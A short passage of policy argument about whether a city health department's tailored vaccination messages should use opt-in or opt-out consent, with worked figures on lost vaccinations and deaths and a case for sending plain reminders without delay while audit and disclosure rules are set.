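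Others would say that strict conditions lead to more deaths. Suppose only 20% of the million would agree to tailored messages under an opt-in rule, while 95% would remain included under an opt-out rule. If tailoring raises vaccination by 0.2 percentage points among those who receive it, the opt-in rule means 1,500 fewer vaccinations. That would mean about 0.75 more deaths if one death is averted per 2,000 vaccinations, or 7.5 if one is averted per 200. For the deadlier disease, this is a serious argument for an opt-out rule, at least for messages based on what people have told the department about themselves.

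The need to reach many people is a weaker argument for dropping the audit or the disclosure, because neither has to reduce the number the department can reach. Delay is the larger danger, because if officials held back every message while they negotiated the conditions, they would also hold back the plain reminder, which in this example produces five times as many vaccinations as tailoring adds. The reminder can go out on the first day, and the city can write the consent form, appoint the auditor and publish its rules before an epidemic begins.
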